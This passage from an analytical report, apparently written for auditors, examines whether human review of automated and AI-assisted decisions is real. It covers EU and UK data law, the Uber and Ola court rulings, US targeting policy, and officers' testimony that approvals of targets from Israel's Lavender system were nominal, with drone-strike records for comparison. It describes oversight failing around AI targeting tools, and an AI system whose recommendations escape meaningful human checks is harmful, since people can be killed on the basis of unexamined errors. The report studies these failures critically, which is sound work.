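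This limits what anyone can cite Cooper's statement for, though it doesn't count against him, since nobody should expect a full account of targeting procedure in a short wartime video. Even if Central Command proved that a person had approved each of the 5,500 targets, an approval could have taken an hour or a few seconds, and it could have rested on outdated intelligence. Investigators' preliminary findings suggest that this happened before the strike on a school in Minab.

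The gaps give the auditor a list of questions for Central Command:

- At what rank does someone give final approval, and can that person delegate it?
- Which checks must staff complete before approval, and who confirms that they were done?
- Can the approver open the underlying imagery and reports?
- How many recommended targets did people reject in the first ten days, and for what reasons?

Central Command could answer most of these questions without identifying a target or a source. The Israeli military claims that analysts independently examine each target Lavender recommends. That claim is easier to test than Cooper's because it is more specific.

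### European and British law

The six conditions are a tool for finding out what happened. An institution can fail one of them without breaking any law. Whether it has broken a law depends on where it operates and what it decides.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid the article through token human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to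 change the decision has to consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time for this review and do not require proof that reviewers catch errors.

The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 of the GDPR harder to avoid in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay debts. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, but the agency withheld details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain how the score was calculated.

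The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Auditors can get this kind of evidence from loan outcomes, without watching loan officers work. It is less certain how far the judgment reaches, because it did not put a number on "strongly" and SCHUFA was a separate company from the lender. The invented insurer's nurses use the insurer's own software, so it could argue that its situation is different.

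British law uses a different test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement qualify. The Act also relaxed restrictions on solely automated decisions, except those using sensitive data such as health records. For most other decisions, a finding that human review was not meaningful used to trigger a near-ban and now triggers safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention. The UK data protection regulator also insists that human input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues complain that suppliers and academic papers rarely explain how to achieve this.

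The EU's AI Act takes a third approach and regulates the design of the system. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the relevant date, an auditor can use Article 14 as a benchmark but cannot treat falling short of it as a breach.

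The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a targeting system like Lavender even if an EU member state's army used one. As a result, the rules for human review can be more detailed for bank loan refusals than for military targeting.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether a company's description of human review was enough. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in the Netherlands, where both had subsidiaries. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. These drivers said software had in effect dismissed them, and they used the GDPR to demand an explanation.

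Uber replied that people made these decisions. It said that its software flagged possible fraud, a specialist risk team in Kraków then investigated, and two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

The appeal judges asked what the team had contributed. Uber had not made clear the reviewers' qualifications or how much they knew, and the judges found insufficient evidence of real human intervention. They concluded that the human part had been little more than a "purely symbolic act", so the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind their deactivations. Uber had objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the judges considered a blanket refusal disproportionate given what the drivers had lost.

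Ola's case was mainly about other decisions. Its software assigned drivers fraud scores and earnings profiles, and deducted money from their pay for rides it classified as invalid. The district court had concluded from Ola's own explanation that nobody reviewed the deductions beforehand, so the company failed the test of whether a human was present. The appeal court ordered Ola to disclose more about how it used the scores and profiles.

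Uber had described a procedure in which reviewers were present and, because two had to agree, apparently had authority too. It had not shown that they were competent or that their work made a difference. Both courts heard essentially the same account of Kraków, but the lower court accepted the existence of the procedure as sufficient, while the appeal court asked for evidence of its substance. Skitka's finding that a second crew member did not reduce errors supports the stricter approach, since two people can approve the same flag without either investigating it.

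After the ruling, Uber maintained that humans had reviewed the deactivations and said that the case concerned only a few drivers between 2018 and 2020. The appeal court held that Uber, which had access to all the records, had failed to show that the reviewers' work was more than symbolic. The court did not establish how long the reviewers spent or how many flags they rejected, so its judgment does not prove that they approved everything. Journalists can't order Uber to produce its records, but they can ask the same questions and report a refusal to answer. Even a court order may not bring quick compliance. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying properly with the appeal ruling.

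### Whether the Pentagon's directive covers Maven

No comparable court ruling exists for American targeting, and officials usually point to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered an update to the directive, which was due in early September. An auditor should judge a statement against the version in force when the official made it. For Cooper's remarks in March and April, that was the 2023 version.

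Some of the policy's requirements match the six conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that operators and commanders must have adequate training to understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The interface must also be "readily understandable to trained operators". These requirements cover competence and information, but the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not specify a review time or an error rate.

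Maven may fall outside the directive altogether. Defense One describes it as generating targets, matching them with munitions and assessing the damage. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions software functions such as alerting operators to potential targets and ranking them, but it treats these as functions of a weapon system. A separate program that sends planners a list of buildings is not obviously part of one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon interprets the category in terms of the drone or munition, although the directive's test concerns the operator's role and not what the system is made of. CSIS wants the update to cover software that directs weapons.

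Even with that change, a decision-support system that waits for a person to press Approve would still fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it does not engage targets without human intervention. This is true even if the person approves everything.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also sees a gap. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, he says of a House proposal that the Pentagon would now need "some kind of governance" for the decision-support systems it used to plan strikes in Iran. The 2023 directive probably does not cover stand-alone targeting software. The laws of war apply to the resulting strikes either way, but an official who cites the directive as proof that people oversee Maven is relying on a rule written for something else.

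### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would set a broader rule. Representative Don Beyer introduced the bipartisan bill in July with Tom Barrett, Sara Jacobs and a fourth sponsor. It would apply to any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". The bill does not define the quoted term, but it seems broad enough to include decision-support software. The bill would exempt systems that defend against incoming missiles and other weapons, and it would leave the directive in force.

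The defence secretary would have to set up procedures that do three things:

1. Identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.
2. Make every decision to kill intentionally with such a system subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop".
3. For the first five years, ensure that a commander or operator verifies each target with a secondary source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence".

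Naming who is responsible would help an auditor considerably, because investigators would have someone to question. The second duty is much looser. The bill doesn't define any of the duty's three terms, and the word "or" lets the Pentagon choose the least demanding one, so having a person watch a screen might count as oversight.

The verification duty comes closest to a testable standard. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* summarises it as a requirement to check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, but the bill requires less. An intelligence summary that a machine drafted and an analyst edited would arguably not be "exclusively" AI-generated. The bill also does not require the second source to be independent of the first. If both relied on the same old satellite image, they would agree but could both be wrong.

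The bill would require the Pentagon to report to Congress, within a year of enactment, on its procedures and how far they had prevented or delayed the use of force. A count of prevented strikes would be rare evidence that the procedures have an effect. But the count alone would make every refusal look like a drawback, because the bill does not require the Pentagon to report whether the rejected targets were wrong.

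U.S. House of Representatives records show that the bill was introduced on 16 July 2026 and referred to the Armed Services Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Axios considered the annual defence policy bill the most likely vehicle for limits on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate committee's version of that bill would instead write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be particularly useful to an auditor because they can show whether a reviewer caught the error.

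### The argument over a fixed threshold

The United States has long resisted a precise international definition of human control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in March 2026, where more than 70 countries supported a binding standard such as "meaningful human control". The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that the laws of war already require human judgment and that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission. Just Security notes that in 2016 the US mission to the UN said its standard was deliberately vague for this reason.

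The objection has some force. A crew defending a ship against incoming drones may have seconds to act, while officers planning a raid on a building may have days. Requiring the same review time in both cases would either endanger the ship or allow officers to plan the raid carelessly. In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, add that the last moment is often the worst time for judgment. Their example is a commander who sets confidence thresholds and abort procedures, then authorises a system to attack enemy armoured vehicles within a fixed area for one hour. They doubt that having an exhausted operator confirm each target in the final seconds would add much, and warn that confirmation may become a ritual.

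Wesley and Poynton also compare human and software accuracy. A former Army commander recalled that the Army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle if he correctly identified 80 per cent of vehicles on flash cards. Experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. This supports using software to recognise vehicles, but it is weak evidence that software can judge whether a man in a city is a fighter or whether a building still has a military use. Wesley and Poynton themselves want the strictest human review for populated areas and human targets.

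An auditor cannot establish a violation of a vague standard. If a unit approved a target in ten seconds, its commander can say afterwards that ten seconds was appropriate in the circumstances. "Good faith" is even harder to check because it concerns a state of mind. In *Testing the Limits*, Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argue that states should have to show, in a way that others can verify, that their use of AI targeting tools complies with the law. The Lieber Institute's article is sympathetic to the need for flexibility but warns that without stronger safeguards the American standard could become a formality. It suggests minimum review protocols and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

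The two positions are closer than the dispute in Geneva implies, because a standard can vary with context and still be definite in each one. An army could require two independent sources and a recent image before anyone approves a strike on a building in a town, and require neither before intercepting an incoming missile. Wesley and Poynton's commander already sets limits in advance and keeps a record of every action, so investigators could compare the operation with its own rules. Whether those rules were strict enough would remain a legal and moral question. But if an army keeps such rules secret, outsiders have only the word "appropriate" and whatever its personnel are willing to tell them.

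## Weighing what operators say: the officers who used Lavender

The Israeli military does not let outsiders inspect Lavender, so most of what outsiders know about its daily use comes from people who worked with it. The main account is +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published on 3 April alongside a Hebrew version on the sister site Local Call and a report in the Guardian. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and had taken part in using AI to choose people to kill.

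### From a score to an air strike

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior militants in their homes, and an intelligence officer first had to build a case against each one. The officer cross-checked evidence of the person's role, found the address and worked out when the person would be home. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members, and its staff could not build tens of thousands of cases by hand.

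According to the officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, learned the characteristics of known militants, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described this as a peak, because the total depended on where the army set the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked using a lower threshold. A separate system, Habsora or "the Gospel", recommends buildings as targets.

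The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. For alleged junior militants, staff no longer had to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. They only had to check that the target was male, because the military wings have no women in their ranks and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. said it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," he told Abraham, adding that he did dozens a day and was no more than "a stamp of approval". The army still had to estimate civilian deaths afterward, and tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted it when the target came home.

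On this account, the check could not catch the mistake that B. considered the most common, because another man's voice would pass. A militant would give his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army would bomb whoever now had it. However attentively B. listened, the review was nominal because he was not checking whether the man was a militant.

### Where the 10 per cent came from

The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. They said that before the army approved the lists, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected, and found that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 per cent of cases. So the army had some reason to trust the system, and B. defended it on those grounds, saying "It has proven itself."

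The 90 per cent accuracy figure is less reliable than it sounds. +972 Magazine describes it in one place as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas, and in another treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside the military wing. The difference matters because Hamas also ran Gaza's civilian government. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender objected that the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. A sample also measures accuracy only at the threshold in use when staff draw it, and a lower threshold would probably lead to more mistakes.

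### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 Magazine that its information systems are auxiliary tools, and that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate under the military's directives and international law. In its reply to the Guardian, which it posted on its website, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". On 7 April a military spokesman quoted by UPI (2024) added that every target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander.

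The fullest version of the reply is a web page by the IDF (2024), *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which dates from June 2024 and which the military last updated on 19 October 2026. It describes the following procedure:

1. A trained and authorised analyst identifies the target, under a standing procedure that binds all intelligence officers. Lavender helps by connecting data about members of armed groups, but a person's presence in the database cannot be the only basis for identifying them as a target.
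2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
3. An operational commander, who is not the analyst, decides whether to strike after hearing from other professionals and weighing legal and humanitarian considerations.
4. Before each attack, staff assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for that particular strike.

The same rules apply to the Gospel, which suggests buildings for the analyst to research. The military says both tools reduce errors and calls the claim that they select targets autonomously "completely false".

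The army also said that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", according to a statement quoted in The Independent's *Israel reportedly used 'Lavender' AI system to ID thousands of dubious targets*. A spokesman quoted in The Washington Times (2024) denied that the army had automatically approved an attack on any Hamas member when 15 to 20 casualties were expected, or that it had targeted any member when 100 civilian casualties were expected.

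The military has not said how long analysts spent on each name, how many names they rejected, or whether staff checked a sample before the army widened Lavender's use. Its denial that Lavender was "a list of confirmed military operatives" is compatible with B.'s account, because officers could have treated a list of unconfirmed suspects as confirmed. Most of the reply concerns what the rules require. The rule that an analyst "must" examine each target does not show that analysts always did. On its web page, the military refers to regulations "in force" and mentions that it updates its procedure as needed, but it does not specify what the procedure required in October 2023.

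One sentence on the page, that the identification of targets is "always done by the analyst", goes beyond stating the rules. If "identification" means more than confirming that a suspect is male, a single target room that accepted Lavender's names without analysis would make this sentence false.

The military had earlier described the Gospel in bolder terms. In a November 2023 post on its website, which The Washington Times quotes in translation, it presented the system as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace" and gave the goal as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Analysts could reach that goal by carefully checking the output of an accurate machine or by accepting every recommendation.

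### What later reporting added

Some later reporting supports the officers on what kind of system Lavender is. A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, describes it as a machine-learning tool that gives percentage scores, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is "simply a database". An intelligence official told the Post that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation from such systems. This is consistent with B.'s account, since his job was to sign off on them.

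The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, immediately after 7 October, the Israeli military had authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians might die (AAP, *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*). Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* reports that the Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed, but objected that the article wrongly suggested a sweeping authority to endanger 20 civilians in each strike. It said commanders had to judge every attack separately.

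This much larger group of witnesses makes +972 Magazine's account of the casualty limits considerably more credible. The order covered many kinds of target, which corrects the impression that the limit was tied to Lavender. None of this helps verify the 20-second figure.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but could not document when, where or how extensively the army had used them. Sylvia (2025) noted that the military had still not given outsiders access to its systems, so they could not determine exactly what the systems do.

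### What the officers were in a position to know

An auditor weighing testimony like this asks what the witnesses saw for themselves, whether they are independent of one another, and how specific their accounts are. The auditor also considers what they stand to gain or lose, how the interviewer found them, which unit and period they describe, and whether any document supports them. A witness can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so the auditor applies them to each claim separately.

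B. knows first-hand how long he spent on a name and what he looked at, and his account of the male-only check is precise enough for a colleague to contradict. His account is also consistent. He mentions errors caused by borrowed phones separately from the check, and a check based on voices would miss exactly that kind of error.

He is less well placed to say what the whole army did. The officers said they had been told, in effect, to treat Lavender's output as an order, but +972 Magazine does not explain who gave the instruction, what form it took, or which of them had seen it in writing. It is also unclear whether any of the six helped check the sample or only heard the result. If an officer is only repeating a figure from a briefing, his account is good evidence that officers believed the figure, but much weaker evidence that it was correct.

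The officers also conceded points that helped the army. B. said that at first they checked the system's results, and all six agreed to some extent that Hamas operates from among civilians. Witnesses who were only trying to damage the army would have had little reason to volunteer these points.

### One witness or several

The 20-second figure comes from B. alone, which is easy to miss in news coverage. UPI attributed the 20 seconds to one officer and a complaint about "constantly being pressured" for more targets to another, although +972 Magazine attributes both quotations to B. UPI also wrote that the Guardian had confirmed the investigation, but according to The Washington Times, Abraham had given the Guardian the same six officers' accounts before publication. The Guardian therefore considered the testimony credible enough to print but did not add an account from a seventh officer.

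The table shows how much support each of the main claims has.

| Claim | Officers cited by +972 Magazine | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 | More than one; number not given | A lecture by an Israeli commander about a similar system; the Washington Post's description. The military calls Lavender a database. |
| It marked some 37,000 people | Four | The military denies that Lavender is a list of confirmed operatives. |
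| Staff checked only that the target was male | More than one; number not given | The military says its directives require independent examination. |
| A review took about 20 seconds | One | The military has given no review time. |
| A sample showed 90 per cent accuracy | More than one; number not given | None from the military. |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilians could die per junior militant | Two, who gave different numbers | The New York Times reported an order with a limit of 20. The military denies a blanket authority. |

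The disagreement over whether the limit was 15 or 20 is slightly reassuring, because people who had agreed on a story would probably have settled on one number. B. also said that the limit rose and fell over time, which could explain the difference.

Later interviews may have added new witnesses. The researcher Sophia Goodfriend also spoke to people over several months for *Kill Lists* in the London Review of Books. But when reporters protect their sources' identities, an outsider cannot rule out that the same officer appears in more than one article.

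### Why they talked and how Abraham found them

B. admitted that he helped kill people after a check he considered worthless. Such an admission could expose an officer to punishment for revealing secrets, and perhaps to prosecution for war crimes. People seldom invent stories that make them look this bad. But anonymity lowers the risk, and an officer might prefer to believe that the machine or the army was responsible. "The machine did it coldly," B. said. "And that made it easier." He also had a political reason to speak, because he thought the bombing would make Israelis less safe in the long run.

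In *+972 and Local Call*, a profile by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Abraham describes two kinds of source. Some feel that they have taken part in crimes and want Israelis to know. Others see nothing wrong with what they did. Both attitudes appear among the Lavender witnesses. One officer who defended the system said that it was not worth spending an analyst's time on a junior militant, and that in war the army had to accept some mistaken attacks. He and the critics disagreed about whether the practice was right but described it in much the same way, which is more useful to an auditor than agreement between two critics.

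The way Abraham found his sources is a weakness. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast from late 2025, he explains that he usually approaches people himself and that one contact leads to the next. Officers who know each other may have served in the same unit and heard the same stories. Abraham also says that his interviews can last for hours, that he looks for evidence of war crimes, and that most of what people tell him is never published. This is normal for investigative journalism, but readers do not know how many officers he approached or whether any of them described careful reviews. The Washington Times reports that an Israeli strike had destroyed the home of a close friend of his. That gives him a motive to look for wrongdoing, but it isn't evidence that he misquoted anyone.

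Israeli law required +972 Magazine to submit the article to the military censor, who can delete passages, and forbids the magazine to reveal what was removed. Either Abraham or the censor could therefore be responsible for missing details such as the names of units. The censor's permission to publish does not confirm the story, because the censor checks what articles reveal about security, not whether they are accurate.

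### Dates and units

The officers disagree about the timing. They dated the sweeping approval to about two weeks into the war. One said the army added everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking systems some weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, the bombing ended at about the time the others say the relaxed procedure began. In the podcast, Abraham says that checking whether the target was male remained the only form of supervision for many months.

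+972 Magazine doesn't resolve the conflict between the accounts. E. may have misremembered, or may have been describing one command while colleagues elsewhere continued the practice. An interviewer could try to settle it by asking each officer to date the practice relative to a known event, such as the ground invasion of late October or the ceasefire of 24 November. The officers said that by April 2024 the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes.

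It is also unclear how many workplaces the six came from. A. and B. had both served in a target operation room, but +972 Magazine does not say whether it was the same one. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. The six each knew someone who knew Abraham, so they are not a representative sample of that workforce.

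### Documents

No published order, log or screenshot shows the male-only check. The best documentary evidence concerns the technology. +972 Magazine obtained a recording and slides of a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", who commanded the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a system that rates people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He was talking about an operation in May 2021, and +972 Magazine does not report that he named Lavender. Still, the lecture shows that the army had built the kind of tool that it denied having in its 2024 statement.

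The colonel also said in the lecture that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", so the lecture supports the official account of human approval as well. It does not show how carefully those people decided.

The official account relies on a standing procedure that the military summarises but does not reproduce on its page, so outsiders cannot check the summary against the text. An auditor who insists on documents from B. should also insist on them from the military, which is far better able to provide them.

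### Cox and Elliott on anonymous sources

Later that April, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott tried to reconcile the two accounts on the international law blog Opinio Juris (*Expedient or Reckless*). Brian Cox, a legal scholar and former military lawyer, objected in the comments to Elliott's understanding of military procedure and to the use of anonymous sources.

Cox argued that neither Elliott nor his readers could find out whether the unnamed officers were unbiased and well informed. He wrote that nobody would convict a defendant on such evidence, yet Elliott was accusing an army of widespread crimes based on "conjecture, innuendo, and hearsay". Elliott, a former journalist, replied that people with this kind of information have good reasons to stay anonymous and that he trusted the outlets' methods. He added that many of their factual claims matched what the military itself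 said.

Cox is right that readers cannot question B. or check his record, but Abraham knew who B. was. Abraham also says that for claims resting on testimony alone he wants at least three sources, and often four or five. That offers some protection against an impostor or a single source who makes things up, though less against a mistake that several colleagues share. The comparison with a criminal trial also sets the standard too high for an audit, because testimony too weak to convict anyone may still be enough to justify demanding the army's records.

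Cox suggested another reasonable reading of the facts, in which the military cares deeply about the law and uses technology to improve its targeting. He offered no evidence for this from Israeli target rooms, so it is no easier to verify than the officers' account.

Elliott overstated his point about corroboration. The two sides agree that Lavender compiles information about people and that a human approves the result, but this doesn't make either side more credible on whether the human examined anything, which is what they dispute. He also cited the pace of the bombing in the first 100 hours as a sign of haste. Those strikes came before the date the officers gave for the approval of Lavender's lists, so they cannot show how analysts later handled the names on them.

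### Design and use

Elliott proposes reconciling the two accounts by reading officials as describing what the tools were designed to do and how targeting is supposed to work, and the officers as describing what happened under the pressure of war. This explains a good part of the dispute. An army can write a rule that requires independent examination, train its staff in it, and still have target rooms where nobody follows it. The military's statement that a commander approves each strike also doesn't conflict with B.'s account, because B. worked at an earlier stage.

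The officers said that the army had changed the rules, not that they had broken them. By their account, it authorised staff to adopt the lists and required them to check only that the target was male. Abraham has said that he concentrates on protocols because they implicate the system and the people who run it. If the army did issue such an authorisation, the official account misdescribes the procedure itself for those weeks, and cannot be defended by distinguishing how the procedure was designed from how it was used. If it did not, the officers either were wrong about their orders or mistook a local commander's shortcut for army policy.

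The two accounts also cannot be reconciled on what Lavender is designed to do. The officers say that it estimates how likely each person is to be a militant, while the military says that it uses no system designed to predict this. These statements cannot both be true of the same system in the same period.

### How far six witnesses can go

How many witnesses an auditor needs depends on the claim. One truthful officer is enough to refute the claim that analysts independently examined every target. If B. approved dozens of men a day after checking only their sex, that claim is false, whatever the directives required. A few people who read an army-wide order could be enough to establish that it existed, preferably if they have a copy. Showing that most target rooms worked this way, or that they did so for months, would take witnesses from many units or a sample of the records.

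The six officers make a strong case that human oversight was nominal for alleged junior militants in at least part of the Israeli targeting system during some of the first weeks of the war. Several described the same minimal check, though they held different views of it, and some of what they said reflected badly on themselves. The military answered mainly by describing its rules. It is reasonable to believe the officers on this point and to treat the 20-second figure as one man's estimate of his own pace.

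The officers' evidence for an army-wide order to adopt Lavender's lists is weaker. Several officers reported one, and it is plausible because the New York Times found that the army issued a sweeping order on civilian casualties in the same period. But nobody has published the authorisation, and the officers' dates for it conflict.

The testimony does not cover the buildings the Gospel identified as targets, or senior commanders, whose verification one officer said was worth an analyst's time. Nor does it show what commanders and lawyers at later stages did with the names B. passed on. An account from an officer in another target room who remembered opening every suspect's file would help show how widespread the practice B. described was, but would not prove B. wrong.

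## Comparing testimony with records released later: US drone crews

The Israeli military has kept its records on Lavender secret, but leaks, lawsuits and official disclosures have made some American records on air strikes public. Former US drone crew members have also described their work publicly, so an auditor can check some of what they said against those records. In these cases, people watched the video, interpreted it and chose the targets, mostly without AI recommendations. The cases show that several layers of human review can fail without a machine's recommendation, but they are not evidence of automation bias.

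### What crews and officials said

A Predator drone has a pilot and a sensor operator, who works the camera and guides the missile with a laser. In November 2015, three former sensor operators, Brandon Bryant, Michael Haas and Stephen Lewis, signed an open letter to President Barack Obama with Cian Westmoreland, a former Air Force technician. They wrote that "the innocent civilians we were killing" had fuelled hatred and helped Islamic State to recruit. They also accused the country's leaders of "lying publicly about the effectiveness of the drone program". Common Dreams' *Former Drone Pilots to Obama* (2015) reproduces the letter in full.

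The letter names no specific strike, date or victim and quotes none of the alleged lies, so an auditor has nothing to look up. The four men had also seen different things. The Japan Times' *Former U.S. drone operators say strikes feed Islamist militancy* (2015) called them all drone operators, but Westmoreland had never been part of a crew. According to Democracy Now!'s *Air Force Whistleblowers Risk Prosecution* (2015), he helped build a station in Afghanistan that relayed drone data, so he witnessed how the network worked but not what a crew saw before it fired.

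Bryant made a more specific claim to the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in 2012. He said a child had walked round the corner of a house in Afghanistan seconds before his crew's missile hit the house. When the crew asked about this in the mission's chat, someone they did not know replied that it had been a dog. Because the claim is about one event, a video or chat log could settle it.

Other people have exaggerated what Bryant said. In 2014 he corrected two legal scholars who had written about his role in the hunt for Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher in al-Qaeda. In *Letter to the Editor from former US Air Force Airman*, Bryant explained that he had helped watch al-Awlaki but never claimed to have killed him. The certificate he received after his service credited 1,626 kills to his squadron, not to him. An auditor should therefore go back to a witness's own words before testing the claims.

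Officials meanwhile emphasised how careful the strikes were. Obama said in 2013 that a drone strike required "near certainty" beforehand that no civilians would be killed or injured. He later called the bombing of Islamic State "the most precise air campaign in history", in a speech that Democracy Now! (2021) replayed.

### The leaked Haymaker slides

A month before the open letter, The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* published secret slides about Operation Haymaker, a campaign against militants in north-eastern Afghanistan in 2012 and 2013. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, had leaked the slides and later went to prison for it.

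One table covers 27 US air strikes over five months. The strikes killed 155 people, all of whom the military labelled EKIA, or "enemy killed in action". Only 19 of the people hit were intended targets, termed "jackpots" in the slides. The table's 70 per cent success rate is 19 jackpots divided by 27 strikes, so the other deaths do not affect it. Over 14 months, air strikes killed 219 people and hit at least 35 intended targets.

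These figures establish that most of the dead were not the people the military was looking for, but not that most were civilians, since a commander's companions may also be fighters. Hale, whom The Intercept quoted anonymously, said that the military labelled the dead as enemies unless evidence proved otherwise. That rule would make the EKIA total useless as a count of fighters, but it comes from his testimony, and the slides use the label without explaining how staff applied it.

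Hale also doubted a slide on a special operations task force that recorded 14 civilian casualty "events" in a year of more than 2,000 missions, saying the true number was much higher. One event can involve several people, so even an accurate count of events would not give the number of victims.

PBS's *Whistleblower comes forward with documents that offer glimpse into U.S. military's drone* compared the Haymaker figures with Obama's "near certainty" standard. The comparison is unfair because Obama announced the standard in May 2013, after the period the slides cover, and it did not apply to strikes in war zones such as Afghanistan. As with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, an auditor has to check whether the rule covered the conduct being audited.

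The slides also make the open letter's charge that leaders lied about effectiveness more plausible. They contain a private assessment that the strikes caused "marginal" disruption to al-Qaeda's safe haven and killed about one al-Qaeda target a year. Proving the charge would require evidence that an official knew of this assessment and told the public the opposite.

Even a detailed record of a strike can leave the victim's identity uncertain. A storyboard of a drone strike in November 2012 records one enemy killed and lists confirmation that he was Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander, as pending. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib in an operation the day before. Either NATO misdescribed the drone strike, or the drone killed someone else.

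### The Uruzgan air strike

On 21 February 2010, while US special forces and Afghan troops were fighting near a village in Uruzgan province, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles on a nearby road. The crew reported that the vehicles were carrying insurgents on their way to attack the troops. Helicopters then fired on the convoy. It was carrying civilians, and the attack killed up to 23 of them and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

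The military released a summary of its investigation three months later. In 2011 it released the larger file, including a transcript of the crew's conversations, under freedom-of-information law. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* uses the transcript and the investigators' interviews to reconstruct the night. At 5:31 a.m. the commander of a gunship warned that his aircraft was running out of fuel. The controller who directed air strikes for the ground troops said they "really need PID" (positive identification) "to start dropping". The ground commander decided the vehicles were still too far away and waited. When the gunship left, the Predator pilot told his crew, "so it's us".

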